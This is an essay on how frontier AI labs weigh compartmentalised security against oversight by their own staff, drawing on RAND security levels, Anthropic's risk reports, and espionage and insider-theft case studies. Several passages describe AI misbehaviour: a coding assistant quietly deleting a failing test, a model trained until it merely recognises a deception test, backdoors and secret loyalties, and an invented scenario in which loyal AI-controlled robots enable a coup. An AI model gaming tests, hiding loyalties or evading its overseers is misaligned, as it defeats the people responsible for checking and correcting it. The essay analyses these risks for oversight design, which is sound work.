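Forethought illustrates this with an invented government project in 2030. Its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces dozens of research teams with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those that control the military's drones and tanks. Outside testers find nothing, because no other organisation is as capable as his. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. Early in the story, dozens of researchers could have told someone what Reeves was doing,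 but he replaces them before he does anything clearly criminal.

Security rules could help a Reeves. In April 2025 many lab employees could use versions of the newest models with few safeguards. Forethought expects companies to restrict that access as the models become more dangerous, as security specialists recommend. But a chief executive might demand an exemption, arguing that unrestricted and unmonitored use made him more productive, and his staff would find it hard to say no. If the researchers were still restricted, he would have much stronger tools than anyone who might object.

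The strength of this argument is uncertain. Forethought says that the scenarios need AI far beyond the systems of 2025, and that some also need armies and governments to have handed over a lot of work to it. The need for helpers has also been an uneven barrier to coups. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions, so enough people cooperated and enough kept quiet. Coups are rare in mature democracies, in Forethought's account because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. The check that AI might remove is therefore strongest in the countries where the frontier labs are.

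Observers can also prevent abuse without reporting anything. Forethought thinks many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy chance came up. An executive who knows that 300 people will see a suspicious change to a model may never order it.

It proposes that companies tell a significant number of employees what their internal models can do and who is using them for what. They would also tell auditors, the executive branch and legislators from every major party. Employees on several teams would have the strongest AI research tools, so that no small group of executives had better ones. Whistleblower protection would be the backup if these measures failed.

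Forethought also wants strong security, and some of its measures resemble RAND's. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review every piece of code. RAND's compartments are aimed at spies, while Forethought would divide the work so that no executive could change a model from start to finish without witnesses. It wants the controls to hold against even the most senior people in the company. It accepts that merging all frontier work into one project could make theft harder, but advises against doing so unless other dangers require it.

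### Errors, decisions and disclosure

According to these arguments, inside observers can find technical errors, contribute judgement to difficult decisions, and tell someone outside when the company does wrong. Kokotajlo expects similar benefits from openness in general. Small teams would lose some of these benefits more than others.

A small expert team could still do most of the work of finding technical errors. Suppose Marram, the invented lab, has a test of whether its newest model deceives its users, and the test contains a mistake. Fifteen specialists who can run the model, read the code and spend a week on it will probably find the mistake sooner than 285 colleagues who skim the report. Kokotajlo's own historical example supports small teams on this point. When physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, a small group worked through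 the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it would not.

He replies that nobody has the equivalent calculations for AI. Engineers can compute a rocket's path from known laws, but no such laws predict which goals a neural network will have after training, and researchers cannot yet measure those goals reliably. So a small team may share one mistaken assumption and have nothing to check it against. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on these problems, but he is counting thousands of outside researchers, and a few hundred more employees would add far less.

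Ordinary staff have one advantage over the specialists in that they use the models all day. An engineer whose coding assistant quietly deletes a failing test has found something that a planned evaluation might miss. A lab with a small safety team can keep this benefit if the engineer can still use the model and has somewhere to send the report, but loses it if only the team may use the model. Another LessWrong reader suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer that arrangement because it would have fewer people to influence to stay hidden.

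Judgement is harder to preserve, because expertise does not settle the questions on Kokotajlo's list. How much risk to accept for a faster release is partly a question of values, and a technically excellent team may answer it badly. Its members also tend to have similar reasons for being there. A company that vets people for discretion and asks them to give up travel, home working and outside contacts will end up with few doubters on the team. It can offset this somewhat by assigning someone to argue against each release, or by including people whose pay does not depend on the company's success. Kokotajlo claims only that more observers would expose the people at the top to a wider range of opinions before they decide, not that the decision would be taken away from them.

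Disclosure is the benefit of having many inside observers that a small team mostly loses, because a lab shrinks the team to have fewer people who could tell. When each person is unlikely to talk, cutting the group from 300 to 15 makes a report of wrongdoing about as unlikely as a leak of a technique.

How much oversight a small team loses depends on the wrongdoing. Few people would withhold evidence that their boss was planning a coup. Even if each person had only a 10% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, a team of 15 would have a 79% chance of producing a report. Small teams do much worse with doubtful cases, such as a safety test that managers postponed twice and then dropped. Each person who knows can find a reason to leave it alone, so the chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. Evidence is needed on whether real employees behave this way, because people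 who know a secret watch one another before they act.

A small team also makes it easier to identify a member who reports a concern. If 300 people read a test report and its contents reach a regulator, the company has 300 possible sources. If 12 people read it, a manager can question all of them in an afternoon, and they all know that beforehand. Anyone who does speak up will also have trouble proving what they say. A claim that a lab's AI has begun to speed up its own research sounds like marketing unless logs, internal messages or a second witness support it. In a tightly run compartment, the logs stay inside and the only possible witnesses are the other 11.

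## The case that a lab can have both

A lab could let ten people copy its model weights while a thousand read its safety test results. People who think a lab can have both security and internal oversight think much of the dispute comes from treating "access" as a single thing. Someone with access to an asset can copy, change or use it. Someone who knows about the lab's conduct knows which tests it ran, what the results were and who decided to go ahead anyway. Thieves mostly want the asset, while a colleague who might object mostly needs to know about the conduct.

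Marram's locked system makes this separation easy for weights. The bolder claim is that a lab can do the same inside its compartments, by sharing a standard record of a project's conduct without revealing its methods. In RAND's FrontierOrg example, Dr. Chen's team would still never see ALPINE's training recipe. But if ALPINE's latest model failed a test for deception, her team would learn of the failure and who had approved the next training run.

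A lab would need to change how it labels documents. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to grade sensitive material by the competitive damage and security risk that disclosure would cause. They do not ask labs to consider what they would lose if their own staff could not read the material. Adding that question would take little extra work, because somebody has to label the document anyway.

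### Security reasons for hearing staff out

RAND's own list of security measures supports this view. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for ways for staff to "report security concerns (including insider abuses) without fear of reprisal", which a lab at ISL5 needs too. They list this measure beside exit procedures for departing staff and training in how to resist spies.

The wording is narrower than critics would like. An engineer who sees a colleague copying files to a personal laptop plainly has a security concern, but "insider abuses" may not cover a manager who quietly drops a failed safety test, because he has exposed no secret. A lab could probably meet the benchmark with a hotline that accepts only reports about theft. Still, anyone who accepts this measure accepts that protecting people who speak up can help protect secrets.

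Internal oversight can help security, because staff who can raise concerns inside the company have less reason to leak. An employee who believes the company is hiding a danger and has nobody inside to tell can either keep quiet or go to a journalist. If a board member will look into it, the employee can report the danger without technical details leaving the company. This does nothing about an employee who sells secrets for money. It also fails if the company listens and changes nothing, because the concerned employee may then be angrier than if she had never spoken up, and she will know more.

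The other reason is that security teams need employees to report suspicious colleagues. Monitoring software records what happens on company systems, but coworkers may notice that someone is suddenly wealthy or asking odd questions about another person's project. People hesitate to report these signs to an office they distrust. If the team that looks for spies also pursues employees who objected to a release, staff will avoid talking to it about either spying or releases. The team also has to handle tips fairly, or it will feed the xenophobia that some people in the industry already fear.

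The size of either effect at an AI lab is uncertain. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past cases to help governments design a reporting programme for AI, and concluded that protection and anonymity make such programmes work better. That fits the argument, but a government programme for uncovering broken rules is different from an internal channel that prevents leaks. Case studies of whistleblowers also can't show how many of their colleagues saw the same thing and said nothing. The security benefits are plausible, but separating assets from conduct would be worthwhile without them.

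Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a channel of this kind. Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously or by name, to the officer responsible for the policy or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. A board member can receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a quarterly account of all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, points out that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not made public when AIWI wrote.

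### Five kinds of information

The ratings below are rough judgements for a typical lab. Here, a thief is anyone who would use the information to copy, build or attack something, and an observer is a staff member trying to tell whether the lab is behaving well.

| Information | Value to a thief | Value to an observer | What the lab could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Low | Let very few people copy the files and let others use the model through an interface |
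| Training recipes | Very high, if the thief has chips and engineers | Usually low, occasionally high | Keep the method in its compartment, but tell staff what the training rewarded |
| Safety test results | Low for scores, high for some of the model's answers | Very high | Circulate scores, limits and decisions, and restrict dangerous detail |
| Incident reports | High until the lab repairs the fault, then low | Very high | Tell a small group at once and everyone else after the repair |
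| Instructions on whom a model must obey | Low, apart from secret trigger phrases | Very high | Show all staff the instructions |

Restricting access to training recipes without weakening oversight is harder than it looks. Suppose a Marram team finds that its model deceives users, and trains it until it passes the deception test. The training might have made the model honest, or only taught it to recognise the test. Someone who sees only the passing score will be reassured in both cases, because the evidence that would distinguish them is in the recipe. Marram could tell its staff in one sentence that it had trained the model on questions resembling the test. This would give a rival a small part of the method, which seems acceptable.

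When an incident report is shared matters more than who receives it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled the blocking of dangerous material in contractors' conversations with the company's models. It also disabled logging, so finding the flagged conversations later meant going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. Before the fault was fixed, such a person could have used a memo describing it to decide where to apply. After the fix, the memo is mostly useful to colleagues who want to know how the company missed the problem and what else it isn't logging.

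A lab could therefore tell twenty people on the first day and everyone a month later. It would need to set the later date in advance, or it could postpone it indefinitely by saying that repairs were still under way.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for instructions on whom a model must obey. *AI Integrity*, by the American think tank IAPS, distinguishes secret loyalties of the kind Forethought fears, which need no trigger, from backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off hidden behaviour. IAPS thinks backdoors are already feasible and that models may become capable of sophisticated secret loyalties in the near future. A thief who learns a trigger phrase can use it, but gains very little from learning that a model obeys its developer before its customers. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its models should behave.

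But a plotter would not write the real instructions in a document that a thousand people read, so observers would need a way to compare the published rules with the training. IAPS recommends auditable records of the data a lab used and its sources, and Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for training that departs from the constitution. Such records contain much of the training recipe, so most staff could see only the result of the comparison.

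### Who reads Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic already separates access to some of its secrets from access to information about its conduct. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. The public version omits some material, but under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic shares the full text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with everyone who has regular company (not government) clearance. By contrast, it described the number of employees who might be capable of stealing a model as "relatively small" when it explained in 2025 which insiders its weight security was not designed to stop.

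So a large company can show its staff detailed evidence about danger without giving them the means to copy a model. But Anthropic has recently narrowed access. Until July, its policy promised the full report to all regular-clearance staff. It now promises the report to at least 200 people, about 4% of the 5,300 the company employed in September. Anthropic made the change because some facts may be both important to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need a compartment, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". The policy doesn't say how to choose the 200, and people from the teams that wrote the report would be poor observers of it.

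The remaining staff probably lose little if the redactions are minimal. Anthropic also expects the 200 to object if the public version hides too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. This is an unusually direct use of inside observers, and it depends on the 200 having access to material that everyone else can't see.

### Where the separation fails

Some documents are useful to both thieves and observers. Suppose Marram tests whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and has promised not to release any model that answers more than 20% of the questions correctly. The report contains the model's answers, which should not circulate widely. It also contains the score, the limit and the name of the person who approved the release. Marram can give the answers to twenty specialists and the rest of the report to all 300 observers. Those observers would then know if the model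 scored 31% and somebody raised the limit to 35% the next day.

They would not know whether the testers had left out the questions the model was best at. Only the twenty could notice that, and some of them wrote the test. So splitting the document makes a broken rule much easier to spot than a bad test. Whoever splits the document can also misuse the grounds for redaction. Anthropic's grounds include public safety, which is easy to defend here, but also trade secrets and "other confidential business information". A manager who wants to bury an embarrassing result can usually find a technical detail in it to justify redacting it.

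Another difficulty is that people can edit the summaries of their own work. In RAND's example, ALPINE's researchers write the summary that Dr. Chen receives. This makes sense when she wants to know about data, because they understand the recipe best. But if she wanted to know whether ALPINE had done something reckless, she would be relying on the people under suspicion. At ISL5 a security officer reviews the summary, but he checks it for secrets, so a false statement could pass. Anthropic's own experts write its reports, which need approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

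Outsiders know it is a weakness that a lab can leave things out of its public reports. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the 186 pages Anthropic released in August and thought better of the company for admitting mistakes, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Careful readers can sometimes see that something is missing. For example, the public contents list of the February 2026 report includes an appendix whose title and text Anthropic removed.

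A lab can make it harder to edit results out of a test report by fixing the report's format before the test, so that a missing score leaves a visible gap. For ISL4, RAND recommends keeping security and access logs on storage that nobody can overwrite, and a lab could keep test results the same way. Anthropic sends its board the internal criticism of each Risk Report with the report, which gives a dissenter some chance of reaching the directors in her own words. These measures don't help if nobody makes a record, as happened with the contractors' flagged conversations.

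One of RAND's ISL4 measures would make the problem worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly different versions of sensitive material, including internal documentation, to trace whoever leaks it. If a lab did this with test reports, two colleagues comparing their copies could find different numbers and not know which were real. A lab that wants observers should not use the technique on records of its own conduct.

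Finally, an observer without raw access has to trust somebody's account. In practice this is true at open labs too, since few people would read ten thousand test transcripts even if they could. It matters more whether someone independent of the author has read them, and whether everyone else can tell which conclusions depend on that reading. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked this way when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis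 would have helped in places.

Embedded evaluators and employees with enough access could check more, though some of that access may have to be to the weights themselves. IAPS lists two ways to look for a hidden loyalty, testing how the model behaves and searching its weights for malicious patterns. A lab can let an auditor run her analysis on the locked system and take away only the findings, but she then has to rely on the people who run the system.

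### Inspectors for every compartment

Supporters of the separation also propose a small oversight staff, cleared for every compartment, to address these difficulties. At Marram this might be six people who do no research, can read any raw record and question anyone, and report to the board. Other employees would read the summaries, and the oversight staff would check that the summaries were true.

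Giving inspectors access across compartments fits RAND's scheme reasonably well up to ISL4, although the inspectors would need strict vetting. At ISL5 it conflicts with the rule that people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, or in a "tightly related set". An inspector with access to all of them would be the most valuable person in the company for a spy to recruit.

As a rough calculation, suppose Marram divides a method among three compartments of 15 people, and each person has the invented 0.5% yearly chance of leaking used earlier. If leaks are independent, the chance that all three compartments leak in a year is about 0.04%. If Marram adds six inspectors who each know the whole method, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 3%, nearly eighty times higher. The real gap would be smaller, since leaks are not independent and Marram would choose its inspectors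 carefully. But an advocate of ISL5 still has good reason to oppose giving six people access to the whole method.

Marram could give each compartment its own inspector, who sees everything inside it and nothing elsewhere. This follows the rule, but each inspector would work alone among the people she watches. Nobody would see a pattern that crossed compartments, such as one team training a model to pass a test that another team had designed. The exception for tightly related sets might allow a single inspector to cover both teams.

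The better solution is to clear the inspectors to review the lab's conduct but not its methods. Like the ISL5 administrators who route Dr. Chen's request, Marram's six inspectors would not see the recipes, but they could read every test result, incident report and approval. A thief who wanted to train a model would gain little from them. If they needed a recipe checked, the compartment's own inspector could read it and tell them whether the summary was accurate.

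Some of the inside observers could come from RAND's independent security assessments. From ISL4 up, assessors test whether each compartment's boundaries hold. They could also check whether each compartment's account of its work matches its records, although a specialist in breaking into systems may not recognise a misleading safety test.

That leaves the hardest cases to very few people. The compartments that would need ISL5 are likely to include research on the most dangerous capabilities, where one inspector's judgement might be the only independent check on a recipe. She can be mistaken or afraid for her job, and the chief executive may have had a say in hiring her. Marram could let only the board dismiss her. It could also let any of the 300 people who read the test results ask her to investigate a particular result, since she can't read everything and they may notice something odd before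 she does.

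## Does theft or sabotage rise with the number of people who have access?

The objection to showing Marram's six inspectors a whole training method and the general case for small teams both rest on the assumption that each extra person who knows a secret makes its loss more likely. This must be true if nothing else changes. It is unclear how large the effect is, and whether the number of people matters more than how much each can access, how the company treats them and how closely anyone watches them.

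### One insider, or two

The formula used earlier for leaks also applies to theft and sabotage. If each of *n* people on an access list has the same chance *p* of turning against the company in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 0.1%, that chance is 63% for a list of 1,000 people and 4.9% for a list of 50.

Under a two-person rule, we need the chance that at least two people have turned. This means also subtracting the years with exactly one, which gives 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The result is 26% for 1,000 people and 0.12% for 50. Cutting the list from 1,000 to 50 makes it about 13 times less likely that at least one person has turned, and more than 200 times less likely that at least two have. As long as *np* is small, these chances are roughly *np* and (*np*)²/2, so halving the list roughly halves the first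 and quarters the second.

Halving *p* has almost exactly the same effect as halving *n*. So if better vetting, closer supervision or fairer treatment of staff could reduce *p* by the same proportion as a shorter access list would reduce *n*, the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the shorter list.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same when the list shrinks, which is doubtful when a foreign intelligence service is looking for recruits. It can study each person much more closely on a list of 50 than on a list of 1,000. Suppose it has enough officers to make serious approaches to 20 employees a year, and each approach succeeds 1% of the time. Its chance of recruiting somebody is then 18% whether the list has 1,000 names or 50. The lab could more easily warn and watch everyone on the shorter list, but the cut alone would not lower the risk. The formula fits people who turn on their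 own initiative, out of greed or anger, better than people targeted by an intelligence service.

People also don't become disloyal independently of one another. A round of layoffs can embitter dozens of employees in the same week, so cases of disloyalty cluster in some years. For the same average *p*, a lab then has more years with no disloyal insider, and usually more years with two or more, than it would if each person's disloyalty were independent.

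The two-person figures overstate the risk in one way and understate it in another. They assume that any two insiders find each other, but two people out of 1,000 who turn separately may never meet, and sounding out a colleague about a theft is dangerous. They also count only people who turn in the same year. If insiders typically stay hidden for five years, the chance that a list of 50 contains two of them at any one time is about 2.6%, more than twenty times the figure above. A two-person rule therefore gives much more protection at a lab that catches insiders quickly.

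### More guards, less security?

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) is the best-known warning that extra people can weaken protection. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote it after the United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 by rushing more guards to its nuclear sites. He described three ways this could backfire.

Hiring more guards can add to the insider risk, since any new recruit might be working for the attackers. Sagan compared this to adding engines to an aircraft. A spare engine keeps the plane flying if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the plane down. Guards may also slacken because they expect their colleagues to do the work, which he called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

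Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same journal. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) begins by adding to Sagan's argument. Sites that expand their guard forces quickly may overwork the guards they have, check new ones less carefully and hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all three had happened at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. Frontier labs have been growing fast too, and OpenAI's plan to nearly double its staff within a year would make careful background checks harder for any company.

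Bunn then listed ways that having more guards helps. A site with very few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor would be disastrous among five guards fighting three attackers but would make little difference among twenty. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so a larger force may also be more willing to fight.

Bunn also showed how much the result depended on the assumption Sagan made about shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried smaller declines, and one case in which guards at first make one another more effective. These rules give the following chances that at least one guard does the job.

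| How each guard's effectiveness changes as guards are added | 1 guard | 2 guards | 5 guards | 9 guards | 15 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 75%, loses 15 percentage points each time (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 75%, shrinks by 15% of its value each time | 75% | 87% | 92% | 87% | 70% |
| Starts at 75%, shrinks by 5% of its value each time | 75% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
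| Starts at 10%, grows by 20% each time up to ten guards, then shrinks by 5% | 10% | 23% | 69% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Two guards are the best number under Sagan's rule but nearly useless under the last one. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data for choosing between such curves, and that the right one probably differs from site to site. He suggested collecting the data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already had to undergo.

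Others objected to the comparison with spare parts. George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, and Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two. Disloyal guards made security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the disloyalty more damaging. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire on its own, but it brought the system closer to backfiring.

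Much of the result of Ghaffarzadegan's simulation comes from how it represents infiltration, so it shows less than it seems to. The number of infiltrators is the number of guards multiplied by the chance of infiltration, which rises as the force grows because the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. A site that hired supervisors along with guards would avoid much of the problem. Ghaffarzadegan similarly concluded that hiring has to come with more control.

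Sagan's point about disloyal recruits applies to researchers too, as does the point about supervision, although labs hire researchers to do research and their presence alone protects nothing. If the number of people at Anthropic who look into odd behaviour grew more slowly than its staff, *p* may have risen along with *n*, in which case the risk would have grown faster than the headcount.

At a Stanford panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders. They started collecting cases together.

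### What the case files count

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one of the first well-documented thefts, in 1992, Leonid Smirnov took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had worked for many years.

This makes access close to a precondition for stealing nuclear material. We still don't know whether a site with 2,000 workers loses more than one with 200, because nobody has compared the thefts with the number of people who worked at such sites and stole nothing. The record also includes only cases in which the thieves were caught or somebody found the material.

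An older RAND study, cited by Bunn and Sagan, found that guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Guards are unlikely to have been 41% of the workforce at most sites, though we can't say how over-represented they were without knowing their actual share. They have keys and a reason to be in the building at night, and few people watch them. Privileged access probably predicted theft better than headcount did, and the same may hold at a lab for the administrators who run the access system.

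About 10% of the crimes in the same RAND database involved conspiracies. The formula for two insiders omits conspiracies in which one colleague recruited another, because it counts only people who turn against their employer independently. Two bodyguards conspired to kill the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, although both belonged to a small group her security service trusted to stand beside her.

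A two-person rule can also fail even when both people are loyal. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, two managers had to act together to open the vault. Thieves took the managers' families hostage, and the managers helped remove £26 million. One manager later stood trial accused of taking part willingly, and the court acquitted him. A longer access list would, if anything, make this kind of attack harder, because thieves need to know which two people to threaten. RAND's ISL5 partly addresses this by hiding who works in a compartment.

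### Spies and saboteurs

The fullest public count of espionage cases comes from PERSEREC, a research centre of the American Defense Department. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, and uses published sources to code their personal backgrounds, jobs and clearance levels. PERSEREC's database had 150 people for the period up to 2001, and *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) had 173 up to 2007. The rising total is weak evidence of a trend, because PERSEREC's 2002 report counted espionage and attempted espionage, while the 2017 report counts a broader class of offences. The 2002 report also acknowledged, in a passage reprinted by History News Network, that classified government records contain more cases.

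The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published yearly totals of clearance holders in the 2010s, which provide a partial denominator of several million. The 209 offenders average about three a year. Even if all of them held clearances, the yearly rate would be very roughly one in a million, a thousandth of the illustrative 0.1%. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would produce about one spy every thousand years, and cutting it to 50 would hardly be worth the trouble.

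The real rate is certainly higher, because the count leaves out spies who were never caught and cases that stayed secret. Most clearance holders also know nothing that a foreign government would pay much for, while a frontier lab's training recipe is worth a great deal. Still, the plausible range for *p* spans several orders of magnitude, and the case for a very short list is much weaker if *p* is near the low end.

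The figures also don't show whether espionage rose and fell with the number of clearances. American authorities arrested 11 people for espionage in 1985, a record. One of them, John Walker, had been betraying Navy secrets for 20 years, so a year's arrests can reflect who had access decades earlier. Herbig's three groups are more useful here because they are sorted by when each person began spying. But a comparison would need the number of clearance holders back to 1947, and what each could read. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) later widened the project to every publicly known case of someone deliberately removing Defense Department resources without permission. That gives researchers more cases, but they still lack data on how many people had access.

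The best evidence on sabotage concerns grievance. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University collects cases of insider computer crime, and Bunn and Sagan quote its 2008 study of insiders who sabotaged critical infrastructure computer systems. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour by 97% of the saboteurs before the attack, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Managers already considered well over half of these insiders disgruntled.

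These percentages describe only saboteurs. To judge how likely an employee who suffers a setback is to become one, a manager also needs to know how common setbacks are among everyone else. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of them a saboteur, and 1,000 suffer a setback in a given year. Someone with a setback is then about 100 times as likely as anyone else to be the saboteur. If 5,000 suffer one, the ratio falls to about 12. In either case, more than 999 in every 1,000 employees with a setback are not saboteurs, and at a frontier lab some of them will be people who objected to a release.

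Even so, grievance probably predicts sabotage better than headcount does, and companies can reduce grievance. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint processes that visibly lead to action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses, none of which costs much. A lab that cuts its access list should also expect some resentment from researchers who lose access to projects they helped build. If those researchers keep access to other sensitive assets, the lab may have reduced *n* for one asset while raising *p* for the rest.

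Many cases involve weak monitoring, although nobody has measured how much risk it adds. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff had to pass two radiation detectors when leaving a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday the institute switched off the more sensitive detector because emissions from a neighbouring building triggered it, and everyone who worked there knew that a theft was less likely to be detected that day.

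Compartments can weaken monitoring. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, investigators in San Diego had seen his emails to a foreign extremist. They and their colleagues in Washington each thought the other office was following the correspondence. Bunn and Sagan blame this partly on the restricted sharing of information that is common in compartmentalised organisations. At a lab, the managers of three compartments might each see one odd request from the same engineer and see no reason for concern. RAND's ISL3, which records and flags exchanges between compartments, would help only if somebody reads the flags from all of them.

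The 2001 anthrax attack is not enough to estimate the rate of theft or sabotage at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, let alone to show whether the rate changed as more people gained access. The United States expanded these laboratories after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, so they might otherwise allow a before-and-after comparison. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial.

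Academic research on insiders does not fill these gaps. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper applying personnel security to AI systems, say that many of the field's established practices have limited evidence behind them. They report that, in known cases, most insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, and that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A formal access list may therefore understate the number of people who could do harm.

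### Three cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the supercomputing data centres where the company trains its AI models. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that the 2024 indictment accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. He allegedly copied the material into a note-taking app and turned the notes into PDFs to avoid notice. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV that does not name him.

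No sensible access list would have excluded Ding from the platform he was hired to build. Narrower permissions within it might have reduced the number of files he could take. Monitoring looks like the larger failure, because he allegedly began stealing files in 2022, and Google noticed some of the uploads and questioned him only in December 2023. He said he was only keeping evidence of his work. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office three times that same week to make it look as if he was there. ABC News does not say what the colleague knew, but someone willing to do that favour might also approve a request under a two-person rule without asking many questions.

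xAI's case against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, is a civil suit. In the complaint it filed in August 2025, the company alleged that Li had copied confidential material about its Grok models shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are a former employer's allegations and carry much less weight than a jury's verdict. If they are true, a shorter list would again have had to leave out someone who was working on the product. Compartments would have restricted him to one part of it, as they would any researcher who moves to a competitor. A block on copying files to personal storage would have addressed the alleged method more directly.

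The third case shows how little an access list can matter. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room used for leadership meetings and government briefings. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that it was wrapped in toilet paper. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

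Alfozan faces one charge of illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. In a 23 November filing, prosecutors said his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from September, many with discussions of what may be trade secrets. They also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

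In October a magistrate denied bail to the OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond, which made the magistrate doubt that he would be risking anything (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, half of it his own money and the rest guaranteed by three friends (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

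Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, according to the criminal complaint summarised in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. If the allegations are true, OpenAI needed a door that kept unauthorised people out, and regular searches for hidden devices. Inviting fewer people to the meetings would not have helped, since a hidden microphone would still have picked up whatever the attendees said.

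Access to routine information may have mattered more. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Most companies wouldn't compartmentalize travel schedules, and a lab that compartmentalized all such information would make ordinary work very difficult.

Two of the three men worked on the material they are accused or convicted of taking, and the other is accused of recording meetings he had no right to attend. A shorter access list would probably have reduced what Ding and perhaps Li could take, but both men would still have been on it. Three cases that came to light are a poor sample, though, because they can't include thefts that a short list prevented.

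### When nobody has turned

The number of people with access matters most clearly when an outsider steals a login. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in the report carried by NDTV, that the company stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including that repository. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's Slack and took details of its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said he reached only channels open to the whole company.

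No employee had to be disloyal in either case. If 4,000 logins open the same store, an attacker needs to trick or hack only one of their owners, and in a given year a person is probably far more likely to be deceived than corrupted. With a *p* of 1%, the formula gives even a list of 50 a 39% chance of losing a login in a year. The formula therefore supports the shortest lists more strongly as a defense against ordinary carelessness than against spies. A hardware security key or a second approval would also reduce *p* here, without removing anybody from the list.

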